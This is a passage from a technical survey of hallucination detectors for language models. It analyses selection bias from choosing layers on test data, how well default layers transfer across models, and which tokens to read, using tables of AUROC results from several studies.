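Layers are not independent, and assuming they are makes the inflation look larger than it is. Neighboring layers are related, so a score that does well by chance at layer 20 is likely to do well at layers 19 and 21 too. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, found a similar overlap when choosing layers for a supervised probe. Ranking the layers by how well they separated labeled answers tended to pick consecutive layers with largely the same information, so they added a penalty for similarity to the layers already chosen.

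A simple case shows the size of the effect. If the AUROCs at every two layers have the same correlation ρ under chance, the average best of 32 becomes

0.5 + 2.07 × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

because the part of the luck that all layers share raises or lowers them together and gives no advantage to picking. With ρ = 0.5, the average best on the 334 passages falls from 0.565 to 0.546, and with ρ = 0.8 it falls to 0.529. In the extreme case of ρ = 1, there is in effect only one layer and no inflation.

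Correlation between layers probably matters more for the Hidden Score than for the Attention Score. Sriramanan and colleagues describe the Hidden Score as "extremely stable across layers", while the Attention Score oscillates from one layer to the next. A stable score gains little from picking a layer, so the Hidden Score's 0.584 is more likely to reflect a faint but real signal. A useless score would reach 0.584 at a single layer fixed in advance only about once in 260 tests. The true figure for the Hidden Score lies between this and one in nine, and finding it would require the AUROCs at all 32 layers and their correlations.

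The relation errors also suggest that the layers' scores are correlated. The Hidden Score's best result on these errors is 0.587. If the 32 layers were useless and independent, their best result would be that low only about once in 150 tests. Correlated layers would explain this, but so would a score that runs in the wrong direction on relation errors, which would put most layers below 0.5.

Correlation between layers also makes a plot of AUROC by layer easy to misread. If neighboring layers hold nearly the same information, a smooth peak across several of them may be one lucky result repeated rather than independent confirmation.

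Other free choices inflate the score further. If researchers also use the test data to decide whether high or low scores indicate hallucination, a useless layer's AUROC of 0.46 becomes 0.54. Even a single useless layer then averages 0.525. Picking one head instead of averaging over heads raises the number of options from 32 to 1,024 for Llama-2-7B. The next table gives the results for 167 hallucinated and 167 correct answers, assuming all options are independent.

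| What researchers pick on the test answers | Average best AUROC of a useless score | One-in-twenty level |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| Direction, at one layer | 0.525 | 0.562 |
| Layer | 0.565 | 0.593 |
| Layer and direction | 0.574 | 0.600 |
| Layer and head | 0.603 | 0.623 |
| Any of the 12,672 Attention Score settings counted earlier | 0.624 | 0.641 |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of options. Going from 32 options to 12,672, almost 400 times as many, raises it only from 0.065 to 0.124. Even the last row is well below the Attention Score's 0.723. The size of the test set matters more. With 25 hallucinated and 25 correct answers, picking the best of just 32 layers gives a useless score an average of 0.671.

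### Smaller tests and higher scores

Picking the best layer can also create a trend across tests of different sizes. Sriramanan and colleagues ran both scores on summaries from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked statements that the source document does not support. Llama-2-7B computed the scores for its own summaries and for those of four other models. Sriramanan and colleagues conclude that LLM-Check "performs better on larger models". They base this on the Hidden Score's AUROC, which is 0.541 on summaries by Llama-2-7B, 0.597 for Llama-2-13B, 0.593 for Llama-2-70B and 0.619 for GPT-4.

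The detection rates in the same table imply how many summaries each test used. The Hidden Score, for example, catches 8.14% of Llama-2-7B's hallucinated summaries at a 5% false-alarm rate, which is 18 out of 221. The tests are balanced, so this model's test used 442 summaries. The other test sizes can be found the same way, and weighting the results by size reproduces the published averages over the four other models.

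| Author of the summaries | Summaries | Average best of 32 useless layers | One-in-twenty level | Hidden Score | Attention Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 442 | 0.557 | 0.581 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| Mistral-7B | 386 | 0.561 | 0.587 | 0.537 | 0.554 |
| Llama-2-13B | 290 | 0.570 | 0.600 | 0.597 | 0.600 |
| Llama-2-70B | 202 | 0.584 | 0.620 | 0.593 | 0.600 |
| GPT-4 | 54 | 0.664 | 0.734 | 0.619 | 0.635 |

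The larger models have fewer summaries in the test, so picking the best layer would lift a useless score more for them. This would produce a rise in AUROC from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4 even if neither score worked on any of these summaries. The scores may work better on summaries by larger models, but we can't tell from these results. Of the ten AUROCs, only the Attention Score on Llama-2-13B's summaries reaches the one-in-twenty level, and it barely does.

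One such result among ten is weak evidence, because any of the ten tests could produce it by luck. In a similar case, Mittal and Mittal tested four detectors on two models using TruthfulQA, and seven of the eight 95% confidence intervals for AUROC included 0.5. The eighth result was an AUROC of 0.590, with an interval from 0.513 to 0.665, which they attributed to the number of tests. If all the detectors were no better than chance and the tests were independent, at least one of the eight intervals would exclude 0.5 about one time in three (1 − 0.95⁸).

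### What later tests of LLM-Check found

Bazarova, Yugay and colleagues (2025) tested LLM-Check on answers that models gave from documents in the prompt, in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, an earlier version of the TOHA paper. LLM-Check's AUROCs were between 0.44 and 0.61, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the Attention Score on FAVA-Annotation. They report in their appendix that they used the Attention Score, computed by the model that wrote the answers, but do not name the layer there. They probably did not use the test answers to pick the layer, since the best of 32 layers would rarely have an AUROC as low as 0.44, even for a useless score.

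Selection inflation explains at most a small part of the drop. The gap between 0.723 and the highest later result, 0.61, is 0.11, while picking among the five good layers on FAVA-Annotation would have added only about 0.03. More likely, the Attention Score works less well on this kind of data. In the RAGTruth test, where the task was also to stay faithful to a source, its AUROC on Llama-2-7B's own summaries was only 0.542, even at its best layer. Bazarova and colleagues may also have used a poor layer for their data, which would lower their results even if the original ones were not inflated.

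Yao and colleagues also included LLM-Check as a baseline on four question-answering datasets and four models, where its AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.71. The results depended heavily on the dataset even for a single model. With the chat version of Llama-2-7B, LLM-Check's AUROC was 0.714 on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, and 0.561 on Natural Questions. It beat perplexity in nine of the 16 combinations of model and dataset and lost in seven. On FAVA-Annotation, by contrast, the Attention Score beat perplexity by 0.19 with Llama-2-7B.

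Results from different papers are also hard to compare because the papers label answers differently. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares labels based on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, with labels from a language model that judges each answer. On Natural Questions, EigenScore's AUROC for a Llama model was 0.816 with the ROUGE labels and 0.686 with the language model's labels. The same change of labels lowered it from 0.720 to 0.638 on SQuAD, a set of reading comprehension questions, and only from 0.752 to 0.734 on TriviaQA. The drop of 0.13 on Natural Questions is twice the inflation from picking the best of 32 useless layers on 334 answers. FAVA-Annotation has human labels, so going from it to a question answering test with automatic labels changes both the task and the labels.

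### Measuring and removing the inflation

Researchers who have already picked a layer on the test data can measure the inflation directly, without assuming that layers are independent.

1. Keep the score of every answer at every layer, and shuffle the labels among the answers at random.
2. Compute the AUROC at each layer with the shuffled labels, and keep the highest.
3. Repeat this a thousand times.
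4. Count how often the best shuffled result matches or beats the real one.

Shuffling the labels removes any link between score and hallucination but keeps the correlations between layers. The average of the best results from the thousand shuffles is what a useless score would get if its best layer were picked on the same answers. The procedure takes seconds because it requires no further runs of the language model. If the researchers also picked a head, a direction or a window, step 2 has to include those choices too, or the result will understate how much picking inflates the score.

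*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) uses a simpler version of this test, shuffling the correctness labels on TriviaQA and recomputing the AUROC of an attention-based detector. This can't reveal whether choosing settings on the test data inflated the original score, because a single shuffled AUROC for a finished detector should be close to 0.5 either way. Detecting that inflation requires repeating the choice of settings on each shuffle.

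Picking the layer on a validation set removes the inflation. Suppose Sriramanan and colleagues had used 83 of their 167 pairs to pick a layer and the other 84 to test it. A useless score would then average 0.5 on the test pairs, whichever layer was picked. The result would be less precise, with the standard error rising from 0.032 to 0.045. Statisticians call the inflation selection bias. Sudhir Varma and Richard Simon in 2006 and Gavin Cawley and Nicola Talbot in 2010 recommended treating the choice of settings as part of training. In cross-validation, that means repeating the choice inside every training fold (nested cross-validation).

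## How much does the result depend on the layer, and does one default suit every model?

Selection inflation disappears when a detector is tested on new answers, but if a layer is actually better, its advantage lasts. Someone without labels must choose a default layer, and needs to know how much a poor choice hurts detection and whether a layer that worked on one model will work on the next. Several studies from 2026 give fairly clear answers for supervised probes, but for training-free scores there are only a few layer curves. The main default that researchers have carried over to newer models, EigenScore's middle layer, has given results ranging from near chance to useful.

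### Layer curves for training-free scores

The main evidence for the middle-layer rule for EigenScore is the curve that Chen and colleagues computed for LLaMA-7B on CoQA. Results from one model and one dataset can't show whether the layers that work well are at the same depth in other models or on other datasets.

LLM-Check's Hidden Score is stable across layers while its Attention Score oscillates, probably because only hidden states carry over from one layer to the next. Each layer computes its own attention weights, and the heads of neighboring layers can have quite different functions. The choice of layer therefore matters little for the Hidden Score but needs care for the Attention Score.

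The Hidden Score's flat curve across layers is only a limited advantage, because even its best AUROC on all errors in FAVA-Annotation was below 0.6 and had little room to fall at other layers. The Attention Score does well at layers 19 to 23 of 32, which are 59% to 72% of the way up and well above layer 16, the layer EigenScore would use in the same models.

HaloScope works best at shallower layers. Du and colleagues found that its AUROC peaked at layers 8 to 14, or 25% to 44% of the way through a 32-layer model. Because it uses a classifier, HaloScope falls between the training-free scores and the probes. These three methods all read the internal states of Llama-type models, but their best layer ranges hardly overlap. Some of the difference may come from the data and tokens, which also varied. Still, the layer a paper recommends for one score is a poor guide for another, even on the same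 model.

### EigenScore's default on two newer models

Wang and colleagues ran EigenScore at the middle layer on answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to questions from five datasets. They also ran a score based on local intrinsic dimension. This score estimates the number of independent directions in which the hidden states vary around a given answer, assuming that true answers lie in a more orderly region. It uses the layer just after the one where the estimated dimension is highest, so choosing the layer requires no labels.

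| Dataset | EigenScore, Llama | EigenScore, Mistral | Local intrinsic dimension, Llama | Local intrinsic dimension, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.525 | 0.709 | 0.506 | 0.527 |
| SQuAD | 0.530 | 0.751 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| HotpotQA | 0.599 | 0.659 | 0.517 | 0.552 |
| TriviaQA | 0.588 | 0.727 | 0.499 | 0.497 |
| PsiLoQA | 0.508 | 0.725 | 0.599 | 0.645 |
| Average | 0.550 | 0.714 | 0.530 | 0.558 |

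With at least 7,405 questions in each test set, the AUROC of a score with no predictive value would have a standard error below 0.01, even if only a fifth of the answers belonged to the smaller group. Chance therefore can't explain the 0.16 gap between the two models. The drop from the founding paper is larger. Chen and colleagues reported 0.804 for LLaMA-7B on CoQA, while the same formula at the same relative depth gives 0.525 there for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two papers label answers differently, which explains an unknown part of the drop.

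Wang and colleagues compared each method's AUROC at the layer it used with its AUROC at its oracle layer, and they describe the gaps for EigenScore and local intrinsic dimension as "relatively large". Picking the best layer in hindsight inflates the oracle AUROC, but that explains little of the gaps, because with so many answers the best of 32 useless layers would average less than 0.02 above chance. So the default layers lowered the AUROC of both scores, and by more than the layer picked by Wang and colleagues' own rule lowered it for probes.

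But the layer is not the main reason that EigenScore did so much worse on Llama than on Mistral. Other methods also did worse on Llama. Predictive entropy, which uses only output probabilities and has no layer to choose, averaged 0.582 on Llama and 0.674 on Mistral, and the best probes averaged 0.725 and 0.853. Llama often keeps writing after it has answered the question, and the extra text distorts the signals that detectors take from the end of the output. When Wang and colleagues cut every answer after its first sentence, EigenScore, still computed at the middle layer, rose to 0.776 on Llama and 0.740 on Mistral. On this evidence, the middle-layer default suits the two models about equally well once the score is computed from a sensible token, although another layer might have suited both better.

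Local intrinsic dimension gained much less from the shorter answers, reaching 0.584 and 0.563. Either its rule for adapting the layer to each model and dataset does not reliably pick a good one, or the score is weak at every layer. The large gap between these results and those at the oracle layer suggests that the rule is at least partly responsible.

A second test of the two founding methods adds little about layers. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) used paired correct and hallucinated texts supplied by the datasets, which the model only read. Averaged over three models and three datasets, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.565 and LLM-Check had 0.500. The test doesn't suit EigenScore, which compares sampled answers. LLM-Check's AUROC was 0.500 on each of the three datasets, which hold between 4,135 and 20,000 examples. A random score would come that close to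 0.5 on all three less than one time in 500, whereas a score that gave every text the same value would always do so. A fault in the adaptation of LLM-Check therefore seems more likely than a fair measurement of the method.

Models that describe images give better evidence on transfer. CLOSE, Wang and Lai's detector, uses four fixed statistics, each of which is a small training-free score. Novelty measures how much the current object mention differs from earlier ones, and drift measures how far the information from the image has faded since the caption began. On the COCO development images, drift had an AUROC of 0.72 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.51 in Qwen3-VL-8B, while novelty had 0.53 in LLaVA and 0.71 in Qwen. Wang and Lai had used labels to pick the layers for each model, but to improve the complete detector rather than each statistic on its own. A training-free score can thus be useful in one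 model and nearly useless in another, even when labels guided the choice of layer.

### Do the same attention heads work across datasets?

A default head is harder to define than a default layer. The seventh head of layer 12 in one model does not correspond to the same-numbered head in another, so a list of heads cannot transfer between models. Within one model, however, the same heads might work on many datasets, and a user could then choose them only once.

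Bazarova and colleagues report roughly this pattern for TOHA, where certain heads separate hallucinated from grounded answers regardless of the dataset. The version that always reads the same four copying heads scored between 0.01 and 0.12 lower in AUROC than the version that chooses heads from labeled answers. The fixed heads capture almost the whole signal in some cases and miss a lot of it in others, and a user would not know in advance which case applied. The comparison also changes both which heads are used and how many, because the labeled version can use one to ten.

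A default based on copying heads could transfer between models, because the rule selects heads by their function rather than their position. Nobody has shown a similar rule for the Attention Score.

### Layer curves for probes

Probes have much better layer curves, and most of them are flat near their peaks. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, trained a small network that reads the hidden states of all the tokens in an answer at one layer and keeps each learned feature's highest value. They tested it on three models' answers to questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and BioASQ, training a separate detector at every second layer. The AUROC rose until 40% to 45% of the model's depth and then declined.

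Moving one step (two layers) from the layer chosen on validation answers lowered AUROC by a median of 0.005, and by less than 0.013 in nine cases out of ten. These figures cover the max-pooling network and a variant that averages over tokens.

When the curve is this flat, the exact position of the best layer means little. Fujikawa and Sato compared seven detectors on Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. On BioASQ, the best layer on the validation answers was 30 for one detector and 76 for another, with the other five in between. Yet all seven AUROCs on the test answers fell between 0.855 and 0.900. They attribute the scatter to curves that are nearly level around their peaks, so that small chance differences determine which layer scores highest. In the two smaller models, with 32 and 40 layers, the best layers for all seven detectors fell within a band of five.

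Not every study's curves are smooth. Wang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression at the layer their selection rule picked in Llama-3.1-8B and at the surrounding layers.

| Position relative to the picked layer | CoQA | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | PsiLoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers before | 0.787 | 0.782 | 0.772 | 0.854 | 0.816 |
| One layer before | 0.802 | 0.831 | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.869 |
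| Picked layer | 0.811 | 0.858 | 0.779 | 0.856 | 0.885 |
| One layer after | 0.813 | 0.831 | 0.776 | 0.856 | 0.792 |
| Two layers after | 0.807 | 0.842 | 0.772 | 0.853 | 0.856 |

On TriviaQA the layer hardly matters. On PsiLoQA the AUROC falls by 0.093 from one layer to the next, then recovers most of the loss one layer later. This dip is better explained by how the probes were fitted than by the layers themselves. The test set has 8,103 questions, which rules out a small sample as the cause, and a model is unlikely to discard information about an answer in one layer and restore it in the next. Each probe learns 4,097 parameters from 9,000 training answers, so it can easily fit chance patterns. Lee and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on large weights raised the oracle-layer probe from 0.935 to 0.957 on instruction-tuned models, a bigger change than most moves between neighboring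 layers produce. A ragged layer curve may therefore reflect how well each probe was fitted more than differences between the layers.

Performance is similar across a wide range of layers, but a poor choice can still do much worse. Wang and colleagues also tried a rule that picks the layer where the training signal looks most consistent across examples. Probes at the layers it picked averaged 0.603 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 0.725 for their best rule.

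### Three candidate defaults for probes

A default for probes could be the middle layer, some other fixed fraction of the depth, or a fixed number of layers before the last. Lee and colleagues tested several of these defaults by fitting a regularized logistic regression to the hidden state of the last token in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B). They used data from TruthfulQA and two dialogue collections, HaluEval and FaithDial. The table gives the AUROC for each default, averaged over the three models.

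| Layer | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way up | 0.855 | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.910 |
| Middle | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Three quarters of the way up | 0.917 | 0.949 | 0.936 | 0.934 |
| Last | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.918 |
| Random | 0.879 | 0.943 | 0.931 | 0.918 |
| Oracle | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |

The middle layer is the best simple default on all three datasets, scoring 0.011 below the oracle layer on average. The true gap may be smaller, because the oracle score is the best of all layers' scores. When Lee and colleagues repeated their tests with nested cross-validation, results changed by up to 0.010, nearly as much as the gap itself.

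A gap of this size can still matter in use, because near the top of the scale a small gain in AUROC removes a large share of the remaining errors. Lee and colleagues also averaged the probes of the five best layers, which they picked by cross-validation on labeled examples, and reached an AUROC of 0.954, 0.013 above the middle layer. They calculate that this improvement cuts false alarms by 15% to 20% at a threshold that catches 90% of the hallucinations.

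The middle layer does well here partly because it is a compromise between the models' best layers. Llama and Mistral have 32 layers, so their middle layer is 16. The best layer was between 12 and 14 for Llama and between 14 and 16 for Mistral. Qwen has 28 layers, so its middle layer is 14, and its best was layer 18 on every dataset. The default was therefore never more than four layers from the best one.

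Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, argue for counting layers back from the last one. They tested probes on three Qwen3 models using trivia questions, grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA). The best layer was typically between the middle and the end, and its distance from the last layer varied less between models than its relative depth. The next table compares their results with the other two studies. Each best layer is a median over datasets, and for Fujikawa and Sato it is a median over detectors as well. Layer numbers may be off by one, because papers count layers differently.

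| Study | Model | Layers | Best layer | Fraction of depth | Layers before the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 0.41 | 19 |
| Lee and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 32 | 14 | 0.44 | 18 |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18 | 0.64 | 10 |
| Fujikawa and Sato | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 14 | 0.44 | 18 |
| Fujikawa and Sato | Mistral-Nemo-12B | 40 | 18 | 0.45 | 22 |
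| Fujikawa and Sato | Llama-3.3-70B | 80 | 36 | 0.45 | 44 |
| Mrykhin and Malykh | Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 19 | 0.68 | 9 |
| Mrykhin and Malykh | Qwen3-8B | 36 | 25 | 0.69 | 11 |
| Mrykhin and Malykh | Qwen3-32B | 64 | 57 | 0.89 | 7 |

Within the Qwen3 family, counting back from the last layer works well. Probing nine layers before the last would be at most two layers off for any of the three models, while using a fixed fraction of the model's depth, 0.69, would miss by 13 layers on the largest. But the nine-layer rule would put the probe at layer 71 of Llama-3.3-70B, where the median best layer is 36. In Fujikawa and Sato's three models, the best layer stays at 0.44 to 0.45 of the depth. Applying that fraction to Qwen3-32B would put the probe at layer 29, which is 28 layers too early.

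Neither rule fits all nine rows. The Llama and Mistral models all peak a little before the middle and the Qwen models all peak later, which suggests that the model family matters more than either rule. Differences between the studies can't fully explain this pattern, because Lee and colleagues used one procedure for all their models and also found that Qwen's best layer came later. Still, nine rows from three studies are weak support for a rule about families.

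The best layer also depends on the data. Mrykhin and Malykh found that, for a token near the end of the answer, it was a median of 15 layers before the last on the trivia questions, 9 on the mathematics and 3 on the medical questions, where the model outputs a single letter. A fixed distance from the last layer that suits one kind of question can therefore be a dozen layers off on another.

These positions show where the peak is, but not how much performance is lost by missing it. The curves are flat, so a default ten layers from the best one could be nearly as good, but it could also be much worse. Lee and colleagues' table of defaults does measure this loss, but only on paired examples and for models of up to 8 billion parameters. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, they took the direction that best separated the paired texts and applied it to answers the model had written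 itself. The AUROC was 0.477, about chance. The best layer may carry over to model-written answers better than the direction did. Fujikawa and Sato's results come from such answers and agree closely with Lee and colleagues' on Llama-3.1-8B. Nobody has tabulated how much performance is lost by using the middle layer on model-written answers across a range of models.

### The region and the exact layer in vision-language models

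Wang and Lai tested four models that describe images, LLaVA-1.5-7B and three from the Qwen family. In all four, both CLOSE's linear classifier and a probe trained on real labels did best at a relative depth of about 0.4 to 0.6. These Qwen models peak earlier than the text-only Qwen models above, which is another reason not to trust a rule based on model family. However, the task is also different, because the classifier reads the first token of an object's name in a caption rather than the end of an answer.

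Earlier studies of LLaVA-1.5 offer an explanation for the region. In roughly the first four layers, the model adds only coarse image features to the text positions. It adds information about particular objects in roughly layers 5 to 18 and refines that information into words in layers 19 to 26. Near the end, it predicts the next token. A classifier that checks whether an object is in the image works best in the second stage, and Wang and Lai read theirs at layer 13.

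CLOSE computes its other statistics at different layers. Drift, which tracks the fading of image information, uses layer 24 of LLaVA's 32. Another statistic measures the model's uncertainty about the next word. It only makes sense where the hidden states already resemble a choice of word, and CLOSE computes it at a relative depth of 0.88 to 0.91 in all four models. The right depth depends on what a formula measures, and for a late-layer statistic like this one, a fixed fraction of the model's depth seems to transfer well.

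Even so, Wang and Lai used labeled development images to pick the exact layers separately for each of the four models. It is unclear how much this helped, but probably not a lot. Putting drift too early lowered the complete detector's AUROC by 0.004 to 0.016, depending on the model, and its position hardly mattered from about 0.65 of the depth onward. Drift is one of several ingredients, so the same mistake would lower the AUROC of a score based on drift alone far more. They also treated small improvements as noise, replacing a set of layers only if the new one did better in at least 19 of 20 paired comparisons on both datasets.

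### Selected layers against arbitrary ones

If the curves are this flat, choosing layers carefully may not help much. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, built a detector that marks where in a text a hallucination begins and continues. To find what they call critical layers, they run correct and hallucinated text through the model, average the states of each kind at every layer, and measure the angle between the two averages. They keep the five attention outputs and the five feedforward outputs where the averages differ most, and join all ten into one vector for each token. This selection uses labels before any training begins. A later robustness check led them to reconsider the choice in an appendix.

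Two of Lee and colleagues' results suggest why such a choice may gain little. They used labels to rank layers by a similar statistic, the distance between the averages of correct and hallucinated texts relative to the spread within each group. Averaging the probes of the top five layers gave an AUROC of 0.943, no better than the 0.944 from averaging the probes of all layers. This ranking tended to pick scattered layers, whereas ranking by the probes' own cross-validated AUROC picked neighboring ones and gave 0.954.

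In the table of defaults, a probe at a random layer had an AUROC of 0.918, the same as at the last layer and slightly better than at a quarter of the depth. On HaluEval the random layer was only 0.018 below the oracle. TruthfulQA is the exception, with a loss of 0.061. A detector that reads ten outputs at once, as Gupta and Buscaldi's does, should depend even less on the choice of layer, because ten outputs from anywhere in the model will usually include some from the good region.

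Averaging over all layers is also a reasonable default, and it removes the need to choose a layer. It scores 0.944, slightly above the middle layer's 0.941, but on TruthfulQA it scores 0.916 to the middle layer's 0.924. Averaging would also work for a training-free score if one first converted the values at each layer to ranks, since different layers produce values on different scales. This requires a set of answers, but they don't need labels.

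### Can training-free scores borrow the probes' default?

The evidence on layer choice is far broader for probes than for training-free scores. The three studies in the table of best layers cover 30 pairs of a model and a dataset, and one of them measured how much performance is lost with several default layers. For training-free scores, the evidence consists of one curve for EigenScore on one model and dataset, LLM-Check's results for three models on FAVA-Annotation, and Wang and colleagues' comparison with oracle layers on two models. None of these gives the AUROC of a training-free score at the quarter, middle, three-quarter and last layers side by side.

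A layer that is good for probes may not be good for scores. Both need the model to hold information about whether the answer is right, and a probe's result shows roughly how much of it a layer contains. But a probe learns which directions in the hidden state to use, while a score's formula is fixed and may miss information that the layer contains.

Lee and colleagues found that, in their data, correct and hallucinated texts differ mostly by a shift of the average hidden state in one direction. That direction alone gives an AUROC of 0.834, and removing it leaves 0.499, about chance, yet it accounts for less than 3% of the variance. Apart from the shift, the two groups are spread out almost identically, with their 20 largest eigenvalues correlating at 0.96 to 0.98. EigenScore, the Hidden Score and the D-Score all measure spread. If the spread within a single text or among sampled answers behaves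 like the spread across texts, which Lee and colleagues did not test, these scores would miss most of what a probe uses, at any layer.

The best layer also differs across the few results available. The Attention Score did best at layer 23 of Llama-3-8B, while probes on the closely related Llama-3.1-8B did best at layers 12 to 14. The datasets differ and the Attention Score's curve is noisy, but a difference of about ten layers out of 32 is too large to ignore when choosing a default.

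## How much does it depend on which tokens are read?

Each hidden state belongs to one token at one layer, so a user who has chosen a layer must still choose a token. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Connecticut, and the model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford. The city lies on the" before it reaches its length limit. The table lists the tokens that each common option would use.

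| Option | Tokens in the example | What it takes to find them |
|---|---|---|
| Last generated token | "the" | Nothing |
| Average over the answer | Every token of the answer | Nothing |
| Last prompt token | The end of the question | Nothing |
| Exact-answer token | "Hartford" | The reference answer or a second model |
| End of the first sentence | The period after "Hartford" | A rule for spotting sentence ends |
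| Prompt plus answer | Every token of both | Nothing |
| Sliding window | The few neighboring tokens with the highest average score | A window length |

The original scores use tokens that take no work to locate. EigenScore uses the last generated token, and the Hidden Score and Attention Score use the prompt plus the answer.

### The last token and the average

In the comparison described earlier, Chen and colleagues found that EigenScore did better with the last token from the middle layer than with the average over tokens from the final layer. Both the layer and the choice of tokens changed, and the final layer was much worse than the middle one, so the comparison can't show that the choice of tokens mattered.

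Fujikawa and Sato give a cleaner comparison, though for trained detectors. They searched the same layers for every option and picked the best on validation answers. Their short answers come from four question-answering sets and average 6 to 35 tokens. Their long answers, to LongFact prompts, run up to 256 tokens. The "maximum" column shows results for their max-pooling network, which keeps the highest value of each learned feature.

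| Model and answers | Last token | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, short | 0.824 | 0.847 | 0.866 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, short | 0.849 | 0.882 | 0.897 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, short | 0.889 | 0.879 | 0.900 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, long | 0.648 | 0.768 | 0.781 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, long | 0.619 | 0.669 | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, long | 0.655 | 0.753 | 0.781 |

On short answers, the average did somewhat better than the last token in the two smaller models and slightly worse in the largest. On long answers, it did better by 0.05 to 0.12. Some of the gap may come from the classifiers, since the last-token probe has a different design from the other two. However, a second probe with a fixed token position gave the same ranking on short answers.

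The maximum did best throughout. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual argument for it, that an average may dilute a strong signal with neutral tokens. But a training-free score can't easily reproduce this result. When Fujikawa and Sato took the maximum of the raw hidden states, before any learned transformation, it did worse than the average in nine of twelve cases. Averaging worked equally well before or after the transformation, to within 0.002.

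A detector can also learn which tokens to use. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) trains one to find the most telling tokens in wrong answers, along with the tokens in correct answers that look most like hallucinations. In Fujikawa and Sato's tests, its basic version scored 0.825, 0.870 and 0.876 on short answers from the three models, no clear improvement over the last token. On the long answers it scored 0.04 to 0.08 higher.

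The last token is a reasonable choice for short answers but a poor one for long answers. The short answers in test data may partly explain why it looked good in 2024. Chen and colleagues note that most answers in TriviaQA have only one or two words, and in such an answer the last token is part of the answer or right next to it.

### The exact-answer token

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let models answer at any length and tested which token position gives the best probe. They define the exact-answer tokens as those whose change would alter whether the answer is correct. In a long reply about the capital of Connecticut, only "Hartford" qualifies. For each position, they trained a logistic regression and chose the layer using validation answers. The table gives the AUROC for two models on TriviaQA, Winobias (a test of gender bias in interpreting pronouns)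 and mathematics questions.

| Token | Mistral-7B-Instruct: TriviaQA | Winobias | Math | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generated | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Last prompt token | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Reading the exact-answer token instead of the last generated one improves results by 0.02 to 0.18, with an average of 0.11. This average is about ten times the gap between the middle layer and the oracle layer for the probes discussed earlier.

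The last prompt token does surprisingly well even though it comes before the answer. Orgad and colleagues suggest that it reflects the model's general ability to answer the question. But it can't separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. When they probed every position from the question to the end of the reply, the signal was strong just after the prompt, weakened through the text that followed, peaked at the exact answer and rose again more weakly near the end.

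For training-free scores, the gain is less reliable. Orgad and colleagues also tested the mean and the minimum of the model's logits, the raw values behind its token probabilities, first over the whole reply and then over the exact answer only. Across the same two models and three datasets, using only the exact answer raised the AUROC in seven of twelve cases, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. The AUROC of the minimum rose from 0.51 to 0.71 on Mistral's mathematics answers but fell from 0.59 to 0.53 on its Winobias answers.

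Finding the exact answer takes help from outside the score. For questions with a fixed set of possible answers, Orgad and colleagues used simple text rules. For open questions they worked in steps:

1. Search the reply for the reference answer. If it is there, those are the exact-answer tokens.
2. If it is not, ask Mistral-7B-Instruct to copy out the short answer, and check that its output really occurs in the reply. Try up to five times.
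3. Drop the question if this never yields a valid answer.

The reference answer is effectively a label, since the researchers decide whether a reply is correct by comparing it with that answer. The first step also mostly finds the tokens of correct replies, while the second mostly finds those of wrong ones. If the second model tends to copy out a slightly longer or shorter phrase, a probe could learn to tell which step found the tokens. Orgad and colleagues dropped the failed cases to avoid a bias of this general kind, but correct and wrong replies still mostly go through different steps.

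A user can locate the exact-answer token without knowing the correct answer. Orgad and colleagues point out that a model could extract every answer, right or wrong. In a trial on 1,000 TriviaQA replies, four models successfully extracted the short answers from their own output 95% to 99% of the time. To save computation, Orgad and colleagues chose a mixed procedure whose first step does require the correct answer. Wang and colleagues reject the token as impractical because a user who had the correct answer would not need the detector, but this objection applies only to that first step, which a user can skip.

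A user would then need no reference answers, only an extra model call per reply. This still relies on a different kind of supervision, because the extracting model learned to follow such instructions from other people's training data. A deployed detector also needs a fallback for replies where extraction fails, because a user can't drop them.

### Cutting the answer after its first sentence

Wang and colleagues propose a substitute that takes little compute. They use the hidden state of the last token in the first sentence, because models often state the answer there. A small program scans the text from left to right for the first period that ends a sentence, skipping periods in ellipses, decimal numbers, abbreviations such as "U.S." and "Dr.", and initials. The rule needs no labels and no second model.

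They describe three kinds of noise that this removes, each with an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

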